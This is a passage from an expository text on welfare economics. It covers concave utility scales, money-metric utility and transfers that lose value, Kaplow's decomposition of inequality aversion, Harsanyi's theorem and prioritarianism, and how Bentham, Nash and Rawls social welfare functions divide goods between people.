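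Yakar Kannai gave conditions for a concave scale to exist in 1977, and Connell and Rasmusen (2017), in *Concavifying the Quasiconcave*, extended them to functions that need not be smooth and to more general spaces. For a smooth utility function, each bundle sets a minimum amount by which the scale must bend at that bundle's level of utility. All the bundles on an indifference curve have the same utility, so the scale must bend there by at least the largest of their minimums. If those minimums have no upper limit, no concave scale exists.

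Rockafellar shows that this cannot happen within a closed and bounded range of bundles that contain some of every good, if preferences are smooth and their indifference surfaces are curved everywhere. But a wider range may include bundles that require a more concave scale. The utility that the least concave scale assigns to Ann's current bundle, relative to nearby ones, can therefore depend on how many distant bundles the planner includes.

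Preferences without a concave scale are hard to detect in practice. Rockafellar notes that concave utility can always adequately model preferences that researchers probe through separate experiments. In a 2012 working paper, Connell and Rasmusen prove that every quasi-concave function has an arbitrarily close approximation that an increasing transformation can make concave. Kannai (1992), in *Non-standard concave utility functions*, shows that all reasonable convex preferences have a concave scale if utilities can take values in an extended number system that includes infinitely large and infinitely small numbers.

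These results make it easier to assume concave utility when predicting what people will buy, but they do not justify the assumption for the Bentham function. For example, a concave function can represent the same preferences as x·y. But if x·y measures how well off people are, the sum of utilities is still higher when one person has (8, 8) and the other has (2, 2) than when they have equal shares.

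## Utility measured in money

Measuring utility in money is another way to fix its scale using only choices between sure bundles. A person's money-metric utility is the least income they would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as they are with their actual bundle. Lionel McKenzie introduced the idea in 1957, and Paul Samuelson named it in 1974.

Suppose Ann ranks bundles by x·y, as before, and both reference prices are 1. If she has (8, 2), any bundle with a product of 16 would leave her equally well off. The cheapest is (4, 4), which costs 8, so her money-metric utility is 8, although her own bundle would cost 10. Her money-metric utility from any bundle (x, y) is 2√(x·y), which is twice the least concave scale. With reference prices p and q, it is 2√(pq) × √(x·y), so for these preferences changing the reference prices changes only the unit.

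The scale has a zero at the empty bundle, and the Nash function needs a zero. The scale also determines who counts as alike, because people who rank bundles the same way have the same money-metric utility function. Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024), in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?*, point out that measures of this kind agree with people's shared judgements. If Ann and Bob have the same preferences and both think that Ann is better off, she gets the higher number. Surveys of life satisfaction may not give that result, since two people in similar situations can use the survey's scale differently.

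### When money-metric utility is concave

The function 2√(x·y) is concave, but most preferences lead to a money-metric utility that is not. Blackorby and Donaldson (1988), in *Money metric utility*, proved that money-metric utility is concave in goods at every set of reference prices only if preferences are quasi-homothetic, which means that spending on each good rises in a straight line as income grows. Someone who always spends half their income on each of two goods meets this condition. It fails when a person spends a growing share of each extra dollar on, for example, travel. Schlee and Khan (2020), in *Money-Metrics in Applied Welfare Analysis*, consider the condition empirically implausible.

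To see why the condition is so strict, take someone with a concave utility function u. The most utility they can get from an income is a concave function of that income, so the income they need to reach a given utility is a convex function of that utility. Money-metric utility is this income, so it is never more concave than u. Khan and Schlee (2017), in *The nonconcavity of money-metric utility*, conclude that if money-metric utility is concave, it must be a least concave scale. It is concave at every set of prices only if utility on the least concave scale rises linearly with income.

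### A transfer that leaks

Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe (2018), in *Who's afraid of aggregating money metrics?*, use a diagram to show that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one can lower total money-metric utility. The two people have the same preferences over two goods, and the richer person has more of both. The richer person gives the poorer one some goods, and each ends up with a mixture of the two original bundles. For each bundle, the diagram has a line whose slope reflects the reference prices and which just touches the indifference curve through that bundle. The further out the line, the higher the money-metric utility. The poorer person's line moves out by less than the richer person's moves in, so the total falls even though no goods are lost.

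Suppose Ann and Bob each want as large a square garden as possible. A garden with sides of s metres needs s four-metre units of fencing and s² square metres of turf. With a units of fencing and b square metres of turf, the longest possible side is the smaller of a and √b, which is a concave function. If both prices are 1, a garden of side s costs s + s², which is the person's money-metric utility. The turf needed grows with the square of the fencing, so these preferences are not quasi-homothetic.

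| | Fencing | Turf | Side of garden | Money-metric utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann before the transfer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bob before the transfer | 5 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Each of them afterwards | 3 | 13 | 3 | 12 |

Ann gains 10 and Bob loses 18. The net loss of 8 is the value of the leftover turf, since each of them now has four square metres more than their fencing can enclose.

If utility were the length of the garden's side, total utility would be 6 both before and after. The money metric gives a different answer because it values each improvement at its cost. Another metre of side costs 4 for someone with a one-metre garden and 12 for someone with a five-metre garden, so it counts three times as much for the person who is already better off.

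Bosmans and colleagues note that differently shaped indifference curves can make the leak as large as one likes. Suppose people can use one unit of the second good with each unit of the first, until they have 1.01 units of the first. The next hundredth of a unit of the first good lets them use about 24 more units of the second. Ann has (1, 1) and Bob has (1.02, 25), and neither wastes anything. At the midpoint each has (1.01, 13) but can use only 1.01 units of the second good. Ann's money-metric utility rises from 2 to 2.02, while Bob's falls from 26.02 to 2.02.

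| | Bentham | Nash | Rawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardens, before | 32 | 60 | 2 |
| Gardens, after | 24 | 144 | 12 |
| Second example, before | 28.02 | 52.04 | 2 |
| Second example, after | 4.04 | 4.08 | 2.02 |

Under the Nash function, the first transfer is an improvement but the second is not. The second is not an improvement even under the member of the power family with p = −50. If we replace the hundredth with ever smaller amounts, Ann's gain shrinks towards zero while Bob's loss stays close to 24, so the transfer must eventually lower any continuous welfare function that always rises when one person gains. Under the Rawls function and leximin, the transfer is an improvement however little Ann gains, because these two rules require only that utility be quasi-concave.

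### Rejecting the measure or adopting maximin

Blackorby and Donaldson held that a welfare measure must favour transfers from richer to poorer people who have the same preferences. They concluded that "social welfare analysis based on money metrics is flawed" (quoted by Bosmans and colleagues). According to Schlee and Khan, Blackorby and Donaldson also used the Debreu-Koopmans theorem to show that a sum of money metrics is not generally quasi-concave in goods. In 1987 they had proposed an alternative that divides each person's income by the cost of reaching a poverty line.

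Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet accept the same test in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* (2011) but draw the opposite conclusion. In their view, the leak "can serve to justify the maximin or the leximin as aggregation criteria". Maximin is also called the Rawls rule. They keep a measure of this type because it expresses a particular idea of fairness, which Maniquet describes in *Fairness and Well-Being* as equality of resources combined with respect for people's own informed preferences.

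Schlee and Khan also prove that the test, together with two other conditions that seem innocuous, gives the worse-off person absolute priority, much as Hammond equity does. Suppose two people have the same preferences, and one has 1 unit of every good while the other has 100. A change that leaves them with 1.01 and 1.02 units must count as no worse, although it destroys nearly 99 units of each good. They find this priority less appealing than the transfer principle that leads to it.

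One of Fleurbaey and Maniquet's welfare functions lets the reference prices vary. It expresses the lowest money-metric utility as a share of the value of all goods in the economy, using the prices that make this share largest. For the gardens, the function equals ½ with equal shares and ⅙ with the original shares. In an economy without production, the outcomes it ranks highest are the market outcomes that would follow if everyone started with equal endowments.

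### Approving only transfers that preserve efficiency

Bosmans and colleagues reject the premise that the other two pairs share. In the garden example, Ann and Bob use everything before the transfer, but eight square metres of turf lie idle afterwards. Whether the transfer is an improvement depends on how much a planner would sacrifice for equality. Insisting that every transfer of this kind be approved means being willing to sacrifice any amount, so only Rawlsian functions meet that requirement.

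They therefore require approval only when a transfer preserves efficiency, meaning that it changes neither the actual totals of goods nor the totals that would be just enough to leave everyone as well off as they are. The garden transfer fails this condition because the totals that would be just enough change from 6 units of fencing and 26 of turf to 6 and 18. If Ann and Bob instead rank bundles by x·y, moving them from (8, 8) and (2, 2) to equal bundles of (5, 5) satisfies it. Their money-metric utilities go from 16 and 4 to 10 and 10, with no leak.

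The theorem of Bosmans and colleagues combines this principle with four other conditions on a social ranking:

- Swapping the bundles of two people with the same preferences makes no difference.
- Small changes in bundles do not cause jumps in the ranking.
- Welfare rises if someone gets more of every good and nobody gets less of anything.
- The ranking depends only on utilities that come from comparing each person's bundle with a nested family of sets of bundles, such as the sets that different incomes can buy.

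A ranking meets all five conditions exactly when it is a continuous, strictly increasing and Schur-concave function of money-metric utilities at some fixed positive prices. The sum of these utilities is one such function, and others approximate leximin arbitrarily closely.

The sum of money-metric utilities equals the cost, at the reference prices, of the cheapest total quantities of goods that would leave everyone as well off. A transfer that preserves efficiency leaves this cost unchanged, so it only moves money-metric utility from the richer person to the poorer one. A Schur-concave function never falls as a result. Other scales do not have this property. One measures each person's utility by the multiple of a fixed reference bundle that would be as good for them as their own bundle. On that scale, even when a transfer preserves efficiency, the poorer person's gain can fall short of the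 richer person's loss by any amount.

The principle's weakness is that it may require very little. For the gardens it requires nothing, because any transfer that brings the two sides closer changes the amounts of fencing and turf that would be just enough. Schlee and Khan cite a 1953 result by W. M. Gorman, which implies that these amounts always stay the same only when preferences are quasi-homothetic and everyone's spending lines have the same slope. Money-metric utility is concave for such people, so averaging their bundles causes no leak. A planner who wants equal gardens can still choose a welfare function that favours them, such as Nash.

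### Which allocations maximise the sum

Schlee and Khan defend a more limited use of the plain sum. They prove that any competitive equilibrium, in which everyone buys the best bundle they can afford and markets clear, maximises the sum of money-metric utilities measured at the equilibrium prices.

The proof is short when the totals of goods are fixed. A person's money-metric utility cannot exceed the cost of their bundle, because that bundle is one way of being as well off as they are. The sum therefore cannot exceed the value of all the goods. In equilibrium, each person has the best bundle they can afford, and no cheaper bundle would be as good. Each person's money-metric utility then equals the cost of their bundle, so the sum equals the value of all the goods.

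The original gardens are an equilibrium when turf and fencing each cost 1, and their money-metric utilities sum to 32, the value of the goods. Equal shares are an equilibrium at different prices, because they leave some turf unused and its market price would be zero. If turf is free and fencing still costs 1, money-metric utility is the length of the garden's side, and the sum is 6 for both divisions.

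An equilibrium can be very equal or very unequal, depending on what people own at the start. If Ann and Bob both rank bundles of two goods by x·y and there are ten units of each good, the sum of their money metrics at prices of 1 and 1 is 20 whether they share equally or Ann has everything. Schlee and Khan conclude that the sum is largely ethically neutral, and they do not recommend maximising it as the only goal. They agree with Samuelson, who foresaw that economists would want to add money metrics across people and called the idea that this has an ethical warrant "an illogical perversion".

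The neutrality depends on the reference prices. If turf costs q, the sum for the original gardens exceeds that for equal gardens by 8q, so the sum is neutral between them only when turf is free. Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Money metric utilitarianism*, report David Donaldson's similar concern that high reference prices for luxuries give more importance to the wealthy. They consider averaging the sum over many possible prices, but find that this still rules out most ideas of distributive justice. Under their conditions, such averages are the only rankings that rely solely on aggregate data, which do not show who has what.

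### What the dispute means for cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis usually adds up what people would pay for a change, or what they would accept instead of it. One standard version uses equivalent variations. A person's equivalent variation is the amount of money that, at present prices, would be as good for them as the change. Fleurbaey and Hammitt note that, when all goods are private, this version amounts to maximising the sum of money-metric utilities at those prices.

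At the reference prices, money-metric utility is income. Hammond (1994), in *Money Metric Measures of Individual and Social Welfare Allowing for Environmental Externalities*, observes that the sum of utilities is then total income, regardless of who receives it. Every pound counts equally, so Bentham's argument for equal wealth fails, as it did on the least concave scale. Hammond objects that this treats a billionaire's gain from slightly better wine as equal to life-saving treatment for a poor child.

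Another common version adds compensating variations, which are the amounts people could give up after a change and still be as well off as before. Its rankings can be contradictory even when people are alike. Suppose Ann has 6 units of money and one room, Bob has 2 units and two rooms, and both rank their situations by money times rooms. If they swap, Bob could give up 2 units and be as well off as before, while Ann would need 1 unit in compensation. The sum is 1, so the swap counts as an improvement. Swapping back then counts as an improvement for the same reason. A sum of money metrics at fixed prices avoids this cycle, because it doesn't change when people who are alike swap bundles.

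Baqaee and Burstein (2026) defend the neutral approach in *Aggregate Welfare with Discrete Choice Across Places and Jobs*. They reject average utility because people's choices do not determine its scale. But they also show that the sum of compensating variations ignores how compensation would change prices, so it can be positive after a pure redistribution even when the winners could not compensate the losers. They instead propose measuring the largest share of its productive resources that the economy could give up while keeping everyone at least as well off as before. This measure shows whether a change creates a surplus but does not settle who should receive it.

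Analysts who want to take distribution into account can weight people's gains. In the scheme that Fleurbaey and Hammitt describe, each weight is the social value of a person's well-being multiplied by what extra money adds to that well-being. With the Bentham function and square-root utility of income, a small gain to someone with an income of 4 gets five times the weight of the same gain to someone with 100. Equal weights make sense if the distribution of income is already the best possible, since moving a little money between people would then make almost no difference to welfare.

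Hammond proposes measuring a change by the equal payment to everyone that would raise social welfare by the same amount. Suppose again that incomes are 100 and 4 and that welfare is the sum of their square roots. A project that gives 21 to the richer person is worth the same as paying both people about 3.9 each, while one that gives 21 to the poorer person is worth about 14.5 each. The unweighted sum of the gains is 21 in both cases.

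Both methods bring back the question of utility's curvature, which the money metric had seemed to avoid. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* argues that democratically accountable decision makers should set moral weights, and that analysts should report effects on welfare and equity separately.

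## Concavity in people's utility and in the social welfare function

Distributional weights can fall as income rises for two reasons. An extra dollar may add less to a rich person's utility, because utility is concave in income. Or society may care less about utility gains to people who are already well off, because social welfare is concave in utility.

If like people share a fixed income, both kinds of concavity favour equal shares. But they can justify different amounts of waste for the sake of equality, and they require different evidence. People's choices may show how quickly extra income loses its value to them, but not how much society ought to care about unequal utilities.

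### Atkinson's function

In 1970 Anthony Atkinson proposed a social welfare function that economists still use to measure inequality. It applies the power family to incomes instead of utilities, adding up, over everyone,

y^(1 − ε)/(1 − ε), or log y if ε = 1,

where y is a person's income and ε is a number that the user chooses. A small extra amount of income counts in proportion to 1/y^ε. If one person has ten times another's income, an extra dollar counts ten times as much for the poorer person when ε = 1, and a hundred times as much when ε = 2.

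Atkinson measured inequality using the power mean of incomes, which is the income that would produce the same welfare if everyone had it. For incomes of $10,000 and $100,000 and ε = 1, this is about $31,600, compared with an average of $55,000. By this standard, equal incomes could produce the same welfare with 43% less total income.

Dalton had instead divided total welfare under equal incomes by actual total welfare. If welfare is the logarithm of income, this ratio for the same two people is 1.05 with income measured in dollars, but 1.16 with income measured in thousands of dollars. Dalton recognised that the measure required an estimate of the income needed for "bare subsistence", at which welfare is zero. Atkinson's measure avoids the problem by comparing incomes.

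The social welfare function applies a single concave function to each person's income, so it does not show why extra income counts for less when it goes to the rich. With ε = 1, each person's utility could be the logarithm of income, with society adding up utilities, or utility could equal income, with society adding up the logarithms of utilities because it dislikes inequality. Foster and colleagues leave both readings open when they describe Atkinson's result as being about "utility (or evaluation) functions".

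Economists have read the function as representing either individual utility or social values. Amartya Sen credited Atkinson's article with reviving "a basically utilitarian perspective" on inequality, but according to an appreciation of Atkinson published by the data centre LIS (2017), nothing in the approach is inherently utilitarian. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) treats the function as the value judgements of a hypothetical independent judge. Atkinson wrote in 1973 that the parameter "may reflect social values as well as individual utility".

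### Kaplow's formula

Kaplow (2008), in *Concavity of utility, concavity of welfare, and redistribution of income*, works out how the two kinds of concavity combine. Let U(y) be the utility of someone with income y, and let W(U) be the value that society places on a utility of U. Social welfare is the sum of V(y) = W(U(y)) over everyone. Differentiating once and then again gives

V′ = W′ × U′,

V″ = W′ × U″ + W″ × (U′)².

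Kaplow measures the curvature of each function by how fast its slope falls in percentage terms. For utility, this is −yU″/U′, which economists call relative risk aversion when they estimate it from choices under risk. For welfare it is −UW″/W′, and for the two combined it is −yV″/V′. Dividing the second equation by the first and multiplying by −y gives

−yV″/V′ = −yU″/U′ + (yU′/U) × (−UW″/W′).

The term yU′/U is the elasticity of utility with respect to income, the percentage by which utility rises when income rises by 1%. So total aversion to income inequality equals the curvature of utility plus this elasticity times the curvature of welfare. The elasticity appears because society's attitude to unequal utilities matters only to the extent that unequal incomes make utilities unequal.

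Suppose that U = log y and W = log U, so that both curvatures are 1. One person has an income of $10,000 and another has $100,000. An extra dollar adds ten times as much utility for the poorer person. But their utilities are 9.2 and 11.5, so the concavity of welfare multiplies the poorer person's weight by only 1.25. An extra dollar therefore adds 12.5 times as much to welfare if it goes to the poorer person. If the two curvatures added up, as economists had tended to assume, the ratio would be 100 to 1.

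The result hardly changes how much waste a planner should tolerate. A small transfer from the richer person to the poorer one raises welfare if more than 10% of it arrives under a plain sum of utilities, or more than 8% with the additional concavity.

The formula also explains the earlier test for the power family, which amounts to requiring that total aversion never be negative.

### Where utility is zero

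Adding logarithms of utilities ranks outcomes as the Nash function does, so the result depends on where utility is zero. If utility is the logarithm of income, changing the unit of income moves that zero:

| Unit of income | Utilities of the two people | Ratio of marginal utilities | Ratio of combined weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 9.2 and 11.5 | 10 to 1 | 12.5 to 1 |
| Thousands of dollars | 2.3 and 4.6 | 10 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
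| Tens of thousands of dollars | 0 and 2.3 | 10 to 1 | no limit |

Kaplow argues that analysts should not set the zero point of utility at their own discretion. It could represent an income below which life would be too miserable to be worth living. The risks of death that people accept, or pay to avoid, give some evidence of how far above that point they are.

Just above the income at which utility is zero, even a small rise in income increases utility by a large percentage, so the elasticity of utility with respect to income is high. It falls towards zero as income grows. Aversion to unequal utilities may therefore matter a good deal when a government sets a minimum income, but much less when it divides taxes between the middle class and the rich. The exception is extreme aversion, as in the Rawls function.

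### When risk aversion exceeds one

Economists often give both functions a constant curvature, α for utility and e for welfare:

U = y^(1 − α)/(1 − α) and W = U^(1 − e)/(1 − e).

The elasticity of utility is then 1 − α, so total aversion is α + (1 − α)e. If α is greater than 1, which many economists think is realistic, total aversion falls as e rises.

For example, if α and e are both 2, total aversion is zero. Utility is −1/y and welfare is −1/U, which equals y. Social welfare is therefore the sum of incomes, and inequality doesn't affect it for a given total, although both curvature parameters suggest strong aversion to inequality. This happens because utility is always negative. The function −1/U is concave when U is positive but convex when U is negative, so it favours unequal utilities here.

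One solution is to choose a negative e. With α = 2 and e = −2, a suitable welfare function is U³/3, which is concave for negative utilities, and total aversion is 4.

Another option is to add a constant that makes utility positive at ordinary incomes. For α = 2, utility becomes c − 1/y. Dalton had already suggested this form because it makes welfare negative below some minimum income and keeps it below a finite limit at high incomes. Suppose utility is zero at an income of $5,000 and e = 2. At $10,000 the elasticity is 1 and total aversion is 4. At $100,000 the elasticity is about 0.05 and total aversion is 2.1, barely more than the 2 that comes from the curvature of utility alone.

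### Facts and values in tax models

Some well-known studies of income tax do not separate the two kinds of concavity. In 1971 James Mirrlees used a utility function that was logarithmic in consumption and applied a further concave function to it, with a parameter β, so total aversion was 1 + β. In 1982 Mirrlees, who supported the plain sum of utilities, explained that the further function was part of people's utility, although a reader could take β for society's dislike of unequal utilities.

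Nicholas Stern assumed in 1976 that utility was close to linear in consumption, and found that a plain sum of utilities gave little reason to redistribute. He preferred a version in which the social value of extra income falls with the square of income, a total aversion of about 2.

Kaplow objects to choosing this total directly, because a principle about how to weigh people's utilities should not reverse when economists revise an estimate of risk aversion. Stern's preference would imply that adding utilities is not egalitarian enough if people turned out to be almost indifferent to risk, and too egalitarian if their risk aversion turned out to be above 2.

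### The premises behind the plain sum

Whether social welfare should be concave in utility is an ethical question. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, observe that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare argued for utilitarianism but took for granted that utilities should be summed. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, tried to justify the summing with his theorem about lotteries.

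Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, restates the theorem's three conditions in terms of what is better for people instead of what they prefer. With equal weights, they lead to a sum of well-being if a fourth premise also holds:

1. What is better for each person follows expected utility theory.
2. What is better overall does too.
3. A prospect that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall, and prospects that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall.
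4. The von Neumann-Morgenstern utility in the theorem measures well-being, apart from its zero and unit.

Broome calls the fourth premise Bernoulli's hypothesis. It is open to Luce and Raiffa's objection, since risk to Ann's well-being could itself be bad for her. Kenneth Arrow rejected the use of this utility scale in ethics in 1951 because it would let the distribution of income be "governed by the tastes of individuals for gambling". Harsanyi wrote in 1975 that the scale shows the "subjective importance" people attach to their goals, not just their attitude to risk. Broome thinks Harsanyi confused a technical term with the ordinary idea of a benefit.

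In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), Sen objected that adding up utilities ignores how they are distributed. Harsanyi replied that it makes sense to dislike unequal incomes because extra money benefits the rich less, but that utilities already reflect this, so penalising unequal utilities as well would count it twice.

This reply assumes that the utilities in the theorem measure well-being, which Sen denied in 1976. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves explains that Sen and later John Weymark accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that overall good is a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. But if each utility is the square root of well-being, this sum favours equal well-being, so someone who is averse to unequal well-being can accept the theorem.

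### Priority for the worse-off

In a 1991 lecture, the philosopher Derek Parfit described what he called the priority view, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Philosophers now call it prioritarianism. Broome notes that economists had been using the idea for years.

Broome defines a prioritarian ranking by two conditions in addition to monotonicity and symmetry. It must satisfy the strict Pigou-Dalton principle for well-being, so the plain sum does not qualify. It must also be separable, as the power family is, so that people whose well-being is the same under each option do not affect the ranking. Leximin is prioritarian, and so is the Nash function if well-being is always positive.

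In *Well-Being and Equity*, Adler defends a continuous version, which sums g(w) over everyone, where w is a person's well-being and g is increasing and concave. Adler reasons that each person has a separate moral claim to have their interests respected, and that gains to the worse-off have greater moral weight. Adler prefers Atkinson's function, applied to lifetime well-being instead of income.

Suppose g is the square root. Well-being of 9 for Ann and 1 for Bob is then as good as 4 for each, because 3 + 1 = 2 + 2. Total well-being falls from 10 to 8, so a prioritarian would accept a loss of up to two units to make them equal.

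Parfit's main argument for priority over equality was the levelling-down objection. If Ann falls from 9 to 1 and Bob stays at 1, they become equal but nobody gains. Anyone who values equality for its own sake seems committed to saying that this is better in one respect. Parfit thought prioritarians avoid this commitment, because for them the value of Bob's well-being does not depend on how well off Ann is.

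Broome replies that we can describe a prioritarian ranking in the same way as an egalitarian one. Since 9 and 1 are as good as 4 and 4, we can give 9 and 1 a value of 8, their total of 10 minus a penalty of 2 for inequality. Levelling down removes the penalty, so a prioritarian could also call it better in one respect.

Broome considers Harsanyi's theorem the best argument for prioritarianism. Its first three premises lead to a sum, which is separable. If equality of well-being is also valuable, the result is prioritarian.

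### Whether the two kinds of concavity can be told apart

The theorem also creates a problem for prioritarians. Under its first three premises, the same function describes how bad inequality is and how bad risk is. If 9 for Ann and 1 for Bob are as good as 4 for each, then an even chance of 9 or 1 must be as good for Ann as 4 for certain.

On the scale w, rising from 4 to 9 is a bigger benefit than rising from 1 to 4. But the two changes count equally when we weigh Ann's possible gains against her possible losses, or her gains against Bob's losses. Broome suggests that one amount of well-being is greater than another if it counts for more when we weigh them up. By this standard the two changes are equal benefits, so √w, not w, measures well-being. A prioritarian who adds up √w is then adding up well-being, as a utilitarian does, but wrongly takes w to be the measure of it.

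Broome does not claim this settles the matter, but it means prioritarians need another account of what makes one benefit bigger than another. Without one, they cannot say how much of the concavity in V comes from people's well-being and how much from society's concern for the worse-off.

Greaves goes further and calls Sen and Weymark's criticism "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that words such as "well-being" probably had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, in which case Harsanyi had no independent quantity to confuse with utility. He proposed a precise meaning for such words and showed that, given this meaning, utilitarianism follows from his premises.

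Prioritarians can reply by measuring well-being separately. They can use judgements of how strong an improvement is, as Alt did. Adler instead uses the preferences that fully informed and rational people would have between whole lives, such as Ann's life in one outcome and Bob's in another. These preferences cover lotteries between lives, so the resulting scale follows expected utility theory. Adler then applies the concave function g as a separate moral step.

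This separates the two kinds of concavity but gives up the third premise. Suppose Ann can have a well-being of 4.5 for certain or an even chance of 9 or 1, and nobody else is affected. The gamble is better for her, because its expected well-being is 5. But if g is the square root, the gamble has a value of 2 and the certain option about 2.12. The prioritarian planner therefore chooses the option that is worse for Ann and no better for anyone else. Adler, who judges lotteries ex post, accepts such cases.

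The main ways of resisting the plain sum each give up a different premise:

| Premise | Who rejects it | What they can hold instead |
|---|---|---|
| What is better overall follows expected utility theory | Diamond, David McCarthy | Fair chances matter, or people with worse prospects have priority |
| What is better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall, even under risk | Wlodek Rabinowicz, Adler | A planner can be more cautious than is best for the person affected |
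| Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility measures well-being | Sen, Weymark | A sum of utilities can be averse to unequal well-being |

Anyone who uses Kaplow's formula faces the same choice. Kaplow infers the curvature of utility from people's behaviour under risk, which amounts to accepting the fourth premise, so a concave W requires giving up one of the other three.

### Concavity chosen for fairness

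The previous arguments treat the concavity of utility as a fact about people. Piacquadio (2016), in *A Fairness Justification of Utilitarianism*, offers a different reading of Atkinson's sum, in which society chooses the functions. These functions are the same for everyone because society treats people impartially, they increase with income because society wants everyone to be better off, and they are concave because society approves of transfers from richer to poorer people. If the chosen functions have the same curvature as people's utility functions, both readings lead to the same policies.

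Piacquadio extends this reading to several goods, using only people's rankings of bundles. The result depends on three axioms about fairness:

- **Possibility of trade-offs.** If everyone but Ann has nothing, society can make up for reducing her to nothing by giving some bundle to any other person.
- **Non-discrimination.** Society must not always prefer giving Bob a smaller bundle to giving Ann a larger one when everyone else has nothing.
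- **Equal-preference transfer.** If two people have the same preferences, moving goods from the better-off one to the worse-off one, so that their bundles become closer, does not lower welfare.

These axioms, together with standard conditions of efficiency, continuity and separability, lead to a sum of well-being indices. To construct the indices, society first chooses a nested family of sets of bundles, as in the theorem of Bosmans and colleagues. Each person is assigned a number according to which set's best bundle, by their own preferences, is exactly as good as the bundle they have. A common function then rescales these numbers, with only as much curvature as is needed to make everyone's index concave in goods. Society can apply a further concave function if it wants to give more priority to the worse-off.

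In the square gardens example, rescaling turns Ann's and Bob's money-metric utilities into the lengths of their gardens' sides. Giving them equal gardens lowers the sum of their money-metric utilities but not the sum of these lengths, so society can approve the transfer without adopting the Rawls function. Piacquadio explains that Fleurbaey and Maniquet arrived at a Rawlsian rule because they used only the indifference curves through people's actual bundles, whereas rescaling also uses the other curves. Rescaling cannot work for preferences that have no concave scale.

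Piacquadio also shows that if analysts add utilities without settling how to compare them, the weight each person gets can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose A's utility is c^(2/3) × l^(1/3) and B's is c^(1/3) × l^(2/3), where c is consumption and l is leisure. One analyst measures consumption in dollars and another in thousands of dollars. They agree on both people's preferences, but the first gives A ten times as much weight relative to B as the second does. If A and B had the same utility function, changing the unit would multiply both utilities by the same number and leave the ranking of allocations unchanged.

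Hosoya assumes concave utility and concludes that averaging does no harm. Piacquadio instead requires that averaging do no harm and derives the concave indices from that requirement. Concavity in Piacquadio's approach therefore doesn't explain why like people should have like bundles, and it gives no independent support for the requirement.

Kaplow rejects direct judgements about how income should be distributed, because income is not the same as utility. The difference is especially clear when some people have disabilities. Piacquadio's rule partly avoids this objection because it respects people's own rankings of bundles. But it uses only those rankings, so evidence that extra goods benefit the rich much less than the poor would not change the rule.

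## People who are not alike

A disability can mean that one person gets less out of the same goods than another. Suppose Ann and Bob have ten units of a good to share, and c units give Ann a utility of 2√c and Bob a utility of √c. Both functions are strictly concave, but they differ, so the proof about averaging does not apply, and each social welfare function favours a different split.

Let Ann's share be a. The sum of utilities is 2√a + √(10 − a), the same formula as in the earlier case where Ann's utility counted twice, so it is again highest at a = 8. The product is 2√(a(10 − a)), which is highest at a = 5. The lower utility is highest when the two are equal, so 2√a = √(10 − a), which gives a = 2.

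| | Ann's share | Bob's share | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentham | 8 | 2 | 5.66 | 1.41 | 7.07 |
| Nash | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 2.24 | 6.71 |
| Rawls | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 5.66 |

Only the Nash function equalises goods, and only the Rawls function equalises utilities. The Bentham function leaves Ann with four times Bob's utility, whereas equal shares of goods would leave her with twice his.

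The Nash function is highest at equal shares here because doubling Ann's utility doubles the product for every split, which leaves the best split unchanged. Differences other than scale can change the best split. If Ann's utility were c instead of 2√c, the product would be highest when she had 6.7 units.

When one person's utility is a fixed multiple of the other's, the Nash function, which is the p = 0 member of the power family, gives them equal amounts. W_p ranks the splits as if Ann had the same utility function as Bob but a weight of 2^p. This weight is above 1 when p is positive, so Ann gets more than Bob, and below 1 when p is negative, so she gets less. At p = −1, for example, she gets 3.9 units and Bob gets 6.1.

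### What each function has to compare

The three functions use different information about people. D'Aspremont and Gevers classify social welfare functions by which changes to utility numbers leave their rankings unchanged. The table below shows how some changes to utility numbers affect Ann's and Bob's shares.

| Change to the utility numbers | Bentham | Nash | Rawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 and 2 | 5 and 5 | 2 and 8 |
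| Double Ann's | 9.4 and 0.6 | 5 and 5 | 0.6 and 9.4 |
| Add 1 to Ann's | 8 and 2 | 4.5 and 5.5 | 1 and 9 |
| Square both people's | 10 and 0 | 5 and 5 | 2 and 8 |

The Bentham function requires utilities to be measured in comparable units. A planner who uses it has to know whether Ann would gain more than Bob would lose, but not which of them is better off. Adding 1 to Ann's utility function therefore doesn't change the planner's choice, but doubling it can.

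The Rawls function requires utility levels that can be compared between people, because the planner has to know who is worse off. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so we can square both people's utilities, or apply any other increasing function to both, as long as it is the same one, without changing the ranking.

The Nash function requires neither, and its ranking doesn't change when one person's utility is measured in a different unit. But the planner has to set everyone's zero in the same way, for example at each person's worst state. d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that the worst state may differ from person to person.

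Levels may be easier to compare than differences. In what Kenneth Arrow called extended sympathy, someone judges whether it is better to be themselves in one situation or someone else in a different one. Such judgements are enough for the Rawls function. The Bentham function also requires a judgement of how much better one situation is. The Nash function avoids this difficulty, but only by leaving out the fact that Bob gets half as much as Ann from everything. Anyone who thinks this fact should affect his share, in either direction, needs a different function.

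### Edgeworth on capacity for happiness

The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth accepted that people like Ann should have more. In his terms, one person has a greater capacity for happiness than another if they get more pleasure from the same means and also gain more pleasure from the same increase in means. Ann meets both conditions. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), Edgeworth also assumed strict concavity, meaning that pleasure rises more and more slowly as means increase.

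In his proof, he hands out the means in small increments, after giving everyone just enough to bring them up to zero happiness. The first increment goes to someone with the highest capacity. The next goes to another person with the same capacity, because the first person would now gain less from it. Eventually these people have so much that a further increment would do more for someone with the next highest capacity, and people in that group begin to receive increments too. People of equal capacity therefore end up with equal means, and people of greater capacity end up with more.

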